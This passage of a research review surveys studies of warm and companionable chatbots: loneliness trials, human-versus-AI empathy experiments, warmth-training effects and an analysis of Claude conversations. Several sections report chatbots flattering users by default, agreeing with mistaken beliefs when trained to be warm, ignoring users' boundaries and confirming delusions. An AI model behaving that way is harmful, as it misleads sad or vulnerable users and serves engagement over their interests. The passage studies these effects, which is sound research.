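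All the experiments on personal conflicts used GPT-4o, and the newest of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested came out in August 2025. The models' age matters more for the claim that chatbots flatter by default than for the experiments, where instructions made GPT-4o flattering or critical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their own experiment to 102 other models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Astra. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the average imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024. Those messages were about economic decisions, which may prompt less flattery than a story about a partner. But the results suggest that models still flatter by default, the tendency that forced Ibrahim and colleagues to edit every neutral reply.

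## Month-long trials of warm and companionable chatbots

Researchers cannot tell from a single conversation whether people tire of a chatbot's friendliness or become attached to it. In several trials, people talked to a warm or companionable chatbot nearly every day for two to four weeks. The conversations usually cheered people up, but in most of these trials they did not make people less lonely, and in the largest one people ended up lonelier.

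### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary a chatbot's warmth by controlled amounts. Written instructions are too imprecise for this, partly because users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, for instance with "talk to me like we're close friends", models following written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale.

The researchers therefore used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

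new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

To find the right numbers, they collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply tried to build a relationship and the other avoided it. An algorithm then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-building replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings researchers can access. At a λ of +1, the model joked, claimed feelings and life experience, confided in users and showed a personal interest in them. At −1 it was formal and distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Asking the model to change its style now moved it by less than a quarter of a point.

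In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and remained almost as coherent. But the model's sycophancy score on standard tests also rose, from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The main trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Its warm versions probably also agreed with people more, so the trial cannot fully separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

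### Four weeks of weekday conversations

In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. They also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. All the measures are on scales from 0 to 100.

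| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer settings |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer settings |
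| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

The gap in how engaging people found the warm and cold versions narrowed, about half because they tired of the warm ones and half because they came to like the cold ones. Preference training usually relies on first impressions. A developer who asked these people on the first day would have measured an advantage for warmth almost three times as large as on the twentieth, even though people never found the warm versions more helpful.

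The moderately warm setting, +0.5, produced the most engagement, the strongest attachment and the greatest wish for AI companionship in future, while the warmer +1 setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this reaction to the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A company that tuned its chatbot for engagement would therefore tend to settle on the level of warmth that also produced the strongest attachment.

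People's mood was 2.5 points better after a conversation with a warm version than with a cold one, and this benefit also shrank over time. By the end of the month, warmth had made no detectable difference to their emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or their social health (0.04), which covered loneliness and social contact. The trial was large enough to rule out an effect larger than about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction.

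Everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so the result concerns warmth rather than chatbots in general. The closest thing to a group without a chatbot is the people who had only one session, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomise who joined which trial, so comparisons with that group need caution. People who discussed politics for a month ended up in better emotional health than those who had a single session, but people who discussed their emotions did not. The randomised comparison between topics points the same way. Although people turn to chatbots for comfort, participants who discussed emotions ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics, which is a tiny difference.

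### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she hardly enjoys any more. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by asking them each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. With the warm versions, liking fell over the month while wanting rose.

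The measured fall in liking is a form of disillusionment. The warm versions had raised people's expectations of friendship, and the feeling of being understood faded fastest with those versions. But the disillusionment was incomplete. People became less impressed with the chatbot but no less attached to it, and their view of its usefulness did not change.

People may also have got used to whichever chatbot they were given. As the novelty of a warm chatbot and the irritation of a cold one wore off, ratings of the two would converge even if nobody felt let down. This could account for much of the change in how engaging people found the chatbots. It explains less well why the feeling of being understood fell with every version, including the cold ones.

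The evidence on wanting has its own weaknesses. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Some may have been sorry to lose the routine or the pay, although neither would explain why those with warm versions were sadder. To see whether people would act on their attachment, the researchers announced at the end that the servers would shut down, and let participants either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and people who had used the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those who had used it once. But people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

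Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's liking and wanting of the chatbot changed. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. That label is too strong, since a slight rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking were enough to put someone in this group, and few of these people would have counted as emotionally dependent.

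The comparison between groups is more useful than the 23%. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Companion apps sell warm chatbots for discussing emotions. For every 11 people who used a warm version this way, instead of discussing politics with a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

### Memory and the warmth of current models

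Giving the chatbot a memory had little effect. The versions with a memory received summaries of earlier conversations, and people noticed, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the versions without one. Memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious, but it did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, or affect users' emotional or social health. Warmth may have partly substituted for memory, since among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions still seemed 13 points more personalised than the other versions. A few weeks of short chats also give a chatbot little to remember, so these results do not show what effect memory would have over years of use.

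Kirk and colleagues measured the warmth of commercial chatbots by giving 100 test messages to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and having GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. The scores rose by almost a point a year. The median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at a λ of 0.28. The closest of the trial's five settings was +0.5, which produced the most attachment.

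Warmth also changed what people believed about AI. After a month with a warm version, people rated AI about 11 points higher on how conscious it seemed, and 5 points higher on whether it really was conscious and had feelings. A single session did not raise the second rating.

### Time spent with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI describe another four-week trial. They asked 981 people to use OpenAI's ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

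Across all the groups, people were slightly less lonely at the end (a coefficient of −0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4) but socialised slightly less (−0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5). Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

The finding about heavy use attracted more concern. By the end of the month, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier (+0.03), socialised less (−0.05), were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (+0.10) and showed more problematic use (+0.04), meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life. These figures account for people's starting scores on each measure.

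But the researchers did not randomise how long people spent talking to ChatGPT. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have used it for longer and become lonelier because of the breakup, which her loneliness score at the start would not reflect. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

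After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, though the advantage disappeared with longer use. The voices also led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.6 with the neutral one, against 4.4 with text), which makes this result harder to interpret. Adjusting for time compares typical voice users with text users who were unusually keen to talk and who may differ in other ways, so it undoes some of the benefit of randomising.

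An automatic classifier judged that the chatbot with the engaging voice ignored the user's boundaries, such as a need for space, in 14% of messages, compared with 3% for the text chatbot. Fang and colleagues suspect this is partly because a chatbot can interrupt people in spoken conversation before they finish their thought.

Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than a free choice of topic (+0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points. These results conflict less than they seem to, because their study compared emotional conversations with policy debates, whereas people with a free choice of topic could also discuss their problems, and did so when they felt the need. Kirk and colleagues also defined reliance as wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot or acting on its advice, which is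 much weaker than emotional dependence.

### Replika against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a commercial companion app, or play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done it, and 155 finished. Neither of the previous two trials tested a commercial companion app or had a randomised group that did something else.

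Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, its users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, by almost half a point on a five-point scale, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Talking to Replika may have given people an appetite for company or reminded them of what they lacked.

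A trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The effects in the larger trials were far smaller, so Guingrich and Graziano could have missed a benefit or harm of that size from Replika.

People who wanted company more at the start of the trial were more likely to see Replika as human-like, attributing feelings and consciousness to it. Those who did so reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, mostly good ones. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the chatbot influences the rest of someone's social life because they see it as human-like. The evidence for this is weak, because they did not randomise how human Replika seemed. People who saw it as human-like also scored no differently on the separate questionnaire about social health, so they may have believed that it was helping them when it was not.

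Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of these, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing for at least a few days after the trial, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. By the time of the survey, 26 people were still playing and 6 (about 9%) were still using Replika. The word games were therefore more habit-forming, which offers some reassurance that companion apps don't hook everyone who tries them, but Wordle is a demanding comparison because it is itself habit-forming. If 9% of everyone who downloads a companion app kept using it, that would still be a great many people.

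### A chatbot or another student

For a lonely person, the practical alternative to a chatbot is often another person. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-term university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know, some texted "Sam", a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and show care, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

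Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although it improved people's mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners. In UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li suggests that this was because Sam didn't need care in return. The students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and looking after someone may be part of what makes people feel less alone, in which case a more caring chatbot would not help.

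A human partner also offers things that no style of conversation can supply. For example, a fellow student can invite you to a party, and a third of the student pairs exchanged contact details at the end, according to Petrova (2026) in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory, which gave them an advantage over Sam. It is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, as De Freitas (2026) notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, but Kirk's results suggest that memory would have made little difference.

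Most of these students were not very lonely to begin with, and they were surrounded by people their own age. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC News that chatbot companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults.

### Why short studies find relief

These results seem to conflict with the best-known evidence in favour of companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that people felt significantly less lonely after a conversation with an empathetic chatbot. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 15 minutes with it worked about as well as talking to another person. A chatbot instructed to be helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a useless one had none. The empathetic chatbot seems to have helped mainly because people felt heard.

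Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured. De Freitas and colleagues asked how lonely people felt around the time of a conversation, while the longer trials used questionnaires about life in general, with items such as "I lack companionship". A pleasant chat can make someone feel less lonely for a while without changing their answers to such a questionnaire. De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to the chatbot every day for a week, and the relief came each time but did not build up from one day to the next. Sam's users likewise felt better after texting but were no less lonely after two weeks.

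Relief that has to be renewed daily still has some value, particularly to someone with no better source of it. It becomes a problem if the chatbot replaces something that would have given longer-lasting relief. A trial can test for this only if it includes a group without a chatbot.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran the largest such trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). They asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with any AI tool they liked, while the others carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI rated the conversations as pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which puts the number of participants at 12,365,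 reports that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family.

In a trial this large, even a small effect can be statistically clear. According to the registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers planned to recruit enough people to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk's study, with 1,996 active participants split between several settings, could easily have missed an effect of that size. The participants also knew which group they were in, and being told to confide in a machine for a month may prompt people to think about whom else they could talk to.

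The harm could also have come from the topic rather than the chatbot. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Osmonbekov that the conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding. This fits the other two trials that randomised the topic, both of which found that emotional or personal conversations left people slightly worse off. If the topic caused the harm, it would make sense to examine how easily chatbots let users go over the same problem night after night. A chatbot that changed the subject, or asked whether the user had told anyone else, might do better, but these trials did not test one.

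Some longer studies do report benefits. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and felt closer to their university than those who did not. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes another randomised study of students. Those with Replika followed a detailed plan that included psychological assessments and help with their studies, while the others had access to counselling and mental health events. Both studies tested something closer to a support programme than to open-ended companionship, and the structure may explain much of the benefit.

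### People who seek out a chatbot

Nearly everyone in these trials talked to a chatbot because a researcher had asked them to, usually for money. This makes the groups comparable, but it also removes much of what people worry about. Participants did not choose a companion they found attractive, give it a name or turn to it late at night because they were upset. Most had a set task of five or ten minutes, so researchers could not observe anyone's use growing out of control, and the trials provide little evidence about compulsive users.

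The error could go in either direction. Someone who seeks out a companion because she has nobody to talk to may benefit more than a volunteer with a full social life, but she may also have more to lose if it replaces the few contacts she has. In Fang's trial, people who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent on ChatGPT, but the researchers could not tell whether the earlier use caused this or the same people were drawn to both.

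In surveys that follow people over time, participants choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. Dunn and her colleague Dunnigan Folk surveyed about 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) reports that lonelier people became more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and that people who did so tended to be lonelier later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) similarly found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, and linked this to less contact with other people. Both patterns would be expected if companions make people lonelier, but also if some people's lives were getting worse for other reasons and a chatbot was one of the things they tried.

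A trial can avoid this problem by starting with people who already use AI and randomly taking it away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely (a coefficient of −0.10), saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16).

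For 84% of these people, the most common use of ChatGPT was getting things done, not companionship. Their written answers suggest that without it they asked other people for help, and that this accounted for some of their contact with others. An assistant could therefore reduce people's contact with each other simply by being convenient, and making it colder would not prevent that.

The evidence is only suggestive. Statistical support for both loneliness results was moderate (p = 0.03 and 0.02), and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better and make an effort to go out. Oddly, the estimate was also larger after participants had started using AI again, though new social habits could explain this.

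The same experiment with devoted users of Replika or Character.AI would come closest to answering the question about companions, but it would be much harder to justify because some users grieve when a company takes their companion away.

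## Experiments comparing machine and human empathy

In the trial with first-year students, the chatbot Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but only the human partners reduced loneliness. Many other experiments have studied the words alone. Researchers show people a caring reply, vary who wrote it or who they say wrote it, and ask how much empathy it contains.

### What text can and cannot show

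*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) divides empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is recognising what someone feels, emotional empathy is feeling something similar, and motivational empathy is caring enough to want to help.

Text alone can demonstrate only recognition of another person's feelings. If the woman with the silent partner describes her evening and the reply suggests that she sounds less angry than afraid of losing her friends, she can check that against what she feels. But she has to take the writer's word for "My heart aches for you." She can only partly check whether the writer wants to help, because a reply can offer useful help without showing whether the writer would have gone to any trouble for her.

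People usually give each other the benefit of the doubt about feelings and motives, but they have good reason not to do the same for a chatbot. When readers learn that a machine wrote a reply, an accurate description of their feelings should therefore lose little of its effect, while a claim to share those feelings should lose more.

### Replies that seem more compassionate

Readers who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote a reply tend to rate the AI's replies as more empathetic. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated how compassionate each reply was on a five-point scale and picked the better one.

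In the first experiment, GPT-4's replies scored 4.08 and the human replies 3.50 (*d* = 0.73). In the next two experiments, half of the participants saw who had written each reply. In the table, the lead is the AI replies' compassion score minus the human replies' score, in points.

| Human writers | AI's lead, authors hidden | AI's lead, authors shown | Chose AI, authors hidden | Chose AI, authors shown |
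|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers picked for their empathy | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% | 57% |
| Trained crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% | 62% |

Revealing who wrote each response cut AI's lead by more than half but didn't remove it. The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

The comparison with "expert humans" is narrow. Hundreds of people rated the replies, but only five crisis-line volunteers wrote the expert replies, and they were trained to talk to callers on the telephone, not to write to an imaginary stranger. The raters weren't in distress themselves. Five untrained writers, whom the researchers had picked from a group of ten, did about as well as the experts.

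Festor and colleagues found a similar pattern with advice to a friend who might be about to break up with a partner. They used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, chosen because earlier readers had thought them the most human. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, GPT-4's advice scored higher than people's on overall quality (*d* = 0.41), on recognising the friend's feelings (0.50) and on seeming motivated to help (0.34). The only part of empathy on which it did no better was sharing the friend's feelings, perhaps because people can mention their own breakups. A second experiment, with 500 participants, gave the same pattern.

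*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) suggests that AI's lead may come from averaging. If you average many people's guesses at the weight of a cow, their errors cancel out and the average beats most of the guessers. A language model has learned from a vast number of people consoling each other, so its replies may resemble an average of theirs, without any one person's clumsiness. This seems plausible to me for short messages to strangers, but averaging would be less of an advantage against a friend who knows the person being consoled and has met their partner.

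### The same words under a different label

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people that isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI by keeping the words the same. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. People who believed this found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it.

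In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote back. Replies attributed to a human scored higher for empathy than those attributed to an AI (*d* = 0.34).

*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025), a small replication done as a Stanford course project, repeated the opening study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It found the same effect among the 272 people analyzed, somewhat larger than in the original (*d* = 0.47).

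In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation of their own, then gave them a reply from either Bing Chat or an untrained person. Each reply was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, and some labels were false. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, these effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt about equally heard by the chatbot and the person.

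In contrast, Festor and colleagues found that the label had no significant effect on any rating in their first experiment. But they excluded the 31% of participants who couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author. For the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a robot or a person. The AI label then lowered ratings of overall quality (*d* = 0.26) and shared feeling (*d* = 0.21).

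This evidence against a label effect is weaker than it appears. In the second experiment, the label's effect on motivation narrowly missed the researchers' strict significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.012). Their participants were also judging advice to someone else, while Rubin's and Yin's had just confided something of their own. Still, the experiments suggest that a label has little effect unless it is hard to miss.

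### Why the label matters

One popular explanation is that people value empathy partly for the time and effort it takes the other person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes this view. A friend who sits through a difficult conversation, for example, gives up an evening to do it.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht ran four experiments with 691 people. Participants chose whether to receive a caring reply from a person or from AI, and the replies were always accurately labeled. They chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies as more empathetic and thought more effort had gone into them. Replies that seemed to take more effort made people feel more heard, particularly when a person had written them.

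People seem to value effort, but they may judge it from the wording of a reply, where chatbots do well. That makes it hard to explain the label effect as people giving machines no credit for trying. Some participants may have found the question about a machine's effort odd and answered as if the machine were human.

The higher ratings for AI also warrant some caution, because people rated only the replies they had chosen. In the last experiment, which used events from participants' own lives, some people might have saved the most painful event for a human reader. The AI and human ratings would then involve different events as well as different authors.

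The idea that people value AI empathy less because they think a machine can't share their experience has better support than the idea that they simply expect less of machines. Rubin and colleagues had AI write replies that stressed understanding, shared feelings or care. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, labeling the replies as AI-written made almost no difference to ratings of those that showed understanding, but it lowered ratings of those that expressed shared feelings or care. Zhao found the same pattern. Lower expectations of machines should have reduced ratings of all three kinds of reply.

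Lower expectations may still explain part of the effect. Festor's participants rated advice lower on overall quality as well as warmth when it was labelled as AI. Wenger and colleagues also point out that people avoid AI advice on many subjects that have little to do with empathy.

The remaining explanation is that people value being chosen. A friend who replies could have spent the evening on something else, whereas a chatbot answers everyone. Some of Rubin's participants preferred to wait for a person who would only read their story and not reply, so the wording of a reply can't explain their preference. But the supposed human in the opening study was a stranger taking part in the same research, who had hardly chosen them. An experiment could separate choice from shared experience by telling some participants that the writer had volunteered to reply and others that the writer had to, but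 none of the studies described here did this.

These results suggest that designers should pay particular attention to a chatbot's claims to have feelings. When a user remembers that a machine wrote the reply, an accurate description of her feelings loses little of its effect, but a claim like "I know exactly how much this hurts" loses more. Labeling a reply as machine-written may not change the user's decisions, however. In the experiments on flattering advice, disclosure lowered trust without reducing the advice's influence.

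### Koko and late disclosure

In all these experiments, people saw the label before they rated the reply. Someone who learns afterwards that a machine wrote the reply has already been comforted by it, and may feel deceived as well as disappointed. The best-known example comes from Koko, an online service where people in distress receive short messages of support from other users.

In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the support service Koko, announced on Twitter that its supporters had used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to help write messages to about 4,000 people. They could edit the model's drafts before sending them. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, and that response times had halved. But he wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them: "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty."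 Koko had already withdrawn the feature when he made the announcement.

Told this way, the episode is a case of disillusionment. A message from a stranger leads people to expect that somebody stopped to think about them. The disclosure removes that expectation, and people value the same words less, even if those words had helped at the time. Rubin's studies fit this account, because people who suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply found it less empathic. However, Zhao's smaller replication found no significant effect of this suspicion.

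Koko is very weak evidence, though. Morris described the results in a few posts, without a paper, a control group or figures on how ratings changed after the disclosure. After critics accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent, he said that users had known about the feature and opted in. He also said that the "people" who found the messages empty were himself and his team. If that is right, Koko's users never experienced a late disclosure.

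### What a model loses when developers train it to be warm

A developer who wants higher empathy ratings can train a model to sound warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured how this changes the model's answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style and told it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

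The researchers gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with answers that could be checked. The original models got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
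|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is well above most of these averages and probably reflects the worst combinations of model and question. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap between warm and original models, but the published version reports that the gap grew by 60%.

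Some of the errors could be dangerous. Most models will tell a user that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) quotes a warm model that called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

Warmth and accuracy seldom conflict when a user just asks for the capital of France, but if she adds that she thinks it is London, a correct answer has to contradict her. Contradicting her feels even less kind if she is sad. People often soften the truth for a friend who is struggling, so comforting words and agreement probably occur together in the text that models learn from, and training that strengthens one may also strengthen the other. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it directly. It fits their finding that anger and happiness, which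 call less for comfort, did not significantly widen the accuracy gap.

They ruled out several other explanations. Training three of the models on cold, blunt rewrites of the same replies caused no comparable loss of accuracy, so the training process itself wasn't the cause. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and refused harmful requests as often. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the loss of accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect, though a smaller and less consistent one. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector also raised sycophancy along with warmth.

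The main weakness is how the study defines warmth. The rewritten replies contained more empathy and informal language, but also more "validating language". A model that learns to validate feelings may also start to validate beliefs, so some of the damage could come from the validation rather than the friendliness. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. It is not yet known whether that would preserve both warmth and honesty. Another limitation is that the researchers tested models from 2024 and counted wrong answers, not harm to users.

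Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence that a model can express care without serving the user's interests. The training made the models sound more caring but also made them less reliable for people who were sad or mistaken. Empathy ratings would not reveal the problem. Ovsyannikova's participants, for example, judged whether a reply was compassionate, impersonal and in tune with the writer's emotions, none of which depends on whether the reply was true. AI's lead in compassion was also largest for bad experiences, when a user is most likely to be sad.

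### Whether users' own empathy changes

People who get used to an AI that never tires of listening might become less patient with friends, or lose practice at comforting them. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, calls this worry "emotional offloading" and compares it to students letting AI write their essays. The Association for Psychological Science article that reports it includes no data, and there is very little direct evidence either way.

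The closest results don't directly test whether using chatbots erodes people's empathy skills. In the experiments on flattering advice, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people measurably worse at taking another person's perspective, but a single conversation is unlikely to erode a skill. Festor and colleagues describe a study in which people rated their own advice as less authentic after seeing ChatGPT's. This shows a loss of confidence, but their advice may have been just as good as before.

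AI might also improve people's empathy. Ong points to a study in which supporters on a mental health platform received AI suggestions for improving their messages, and the results often seemed more empathic than messages that people wrote alone. The study doesn't show that the supporters would write better messages once the suggestions stopped. To test whether AI makes people themselves more empathic, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to confide in a chatbot for several months, then ask each person's friends how well that person listens.

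## Evidence from chat logs, users' accounts and court cases

Chat logs, forum posts and court files, unlike the experimental trials, come from people who chose on their own to use a chatbot, sometimes during a crisis.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, call a person disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They give the example of a doctor, who has the potential to override a patient's wishes, even if this never happens, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and knows far more than the patient.

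The potential takes three forms, and the woman with the silent partner could encounter all three. If Claude confirms that her partner is manipulative, the conversation has reality distortion potential. If she lets Claude decide what should matter to her, such as protecting herself before talking to him, the conversation has value judgement distortion potential. If Claude writes the angry message and she sends it unchanged, the conversation has action distortion potential. Anthropic uses almost the same example in its summary of the research.

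To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations through Clio, a tool that shows researchers only general patterns. The sample was almost 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, which left about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form. It also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as an expression of regret.

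| Form of potential | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations that Opus rated only moderate, so its figure for action distortion can exceed the figure for severe cases. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each form. At the first rate in the table, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

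The researchers checked Opus's ratings against those of one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven measures. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would do so in every case except the severe ones.

The check covered only 50 conversations, which matters most for the severe rates. If Opus wrongly rated just 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the reported 1 in 1,300, and a check that small could not reliably detect them. Opus did wrongly flag some conversations as showing a user who treated Claude as a master, when the user had told Claude to call *them* "Master". The rates may also leave out real cases. In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings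 would have flagged as moderate or severe, and people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so. The rates are therefore best read as rough orders of magnitude.

### Which conversations, and what happened in them

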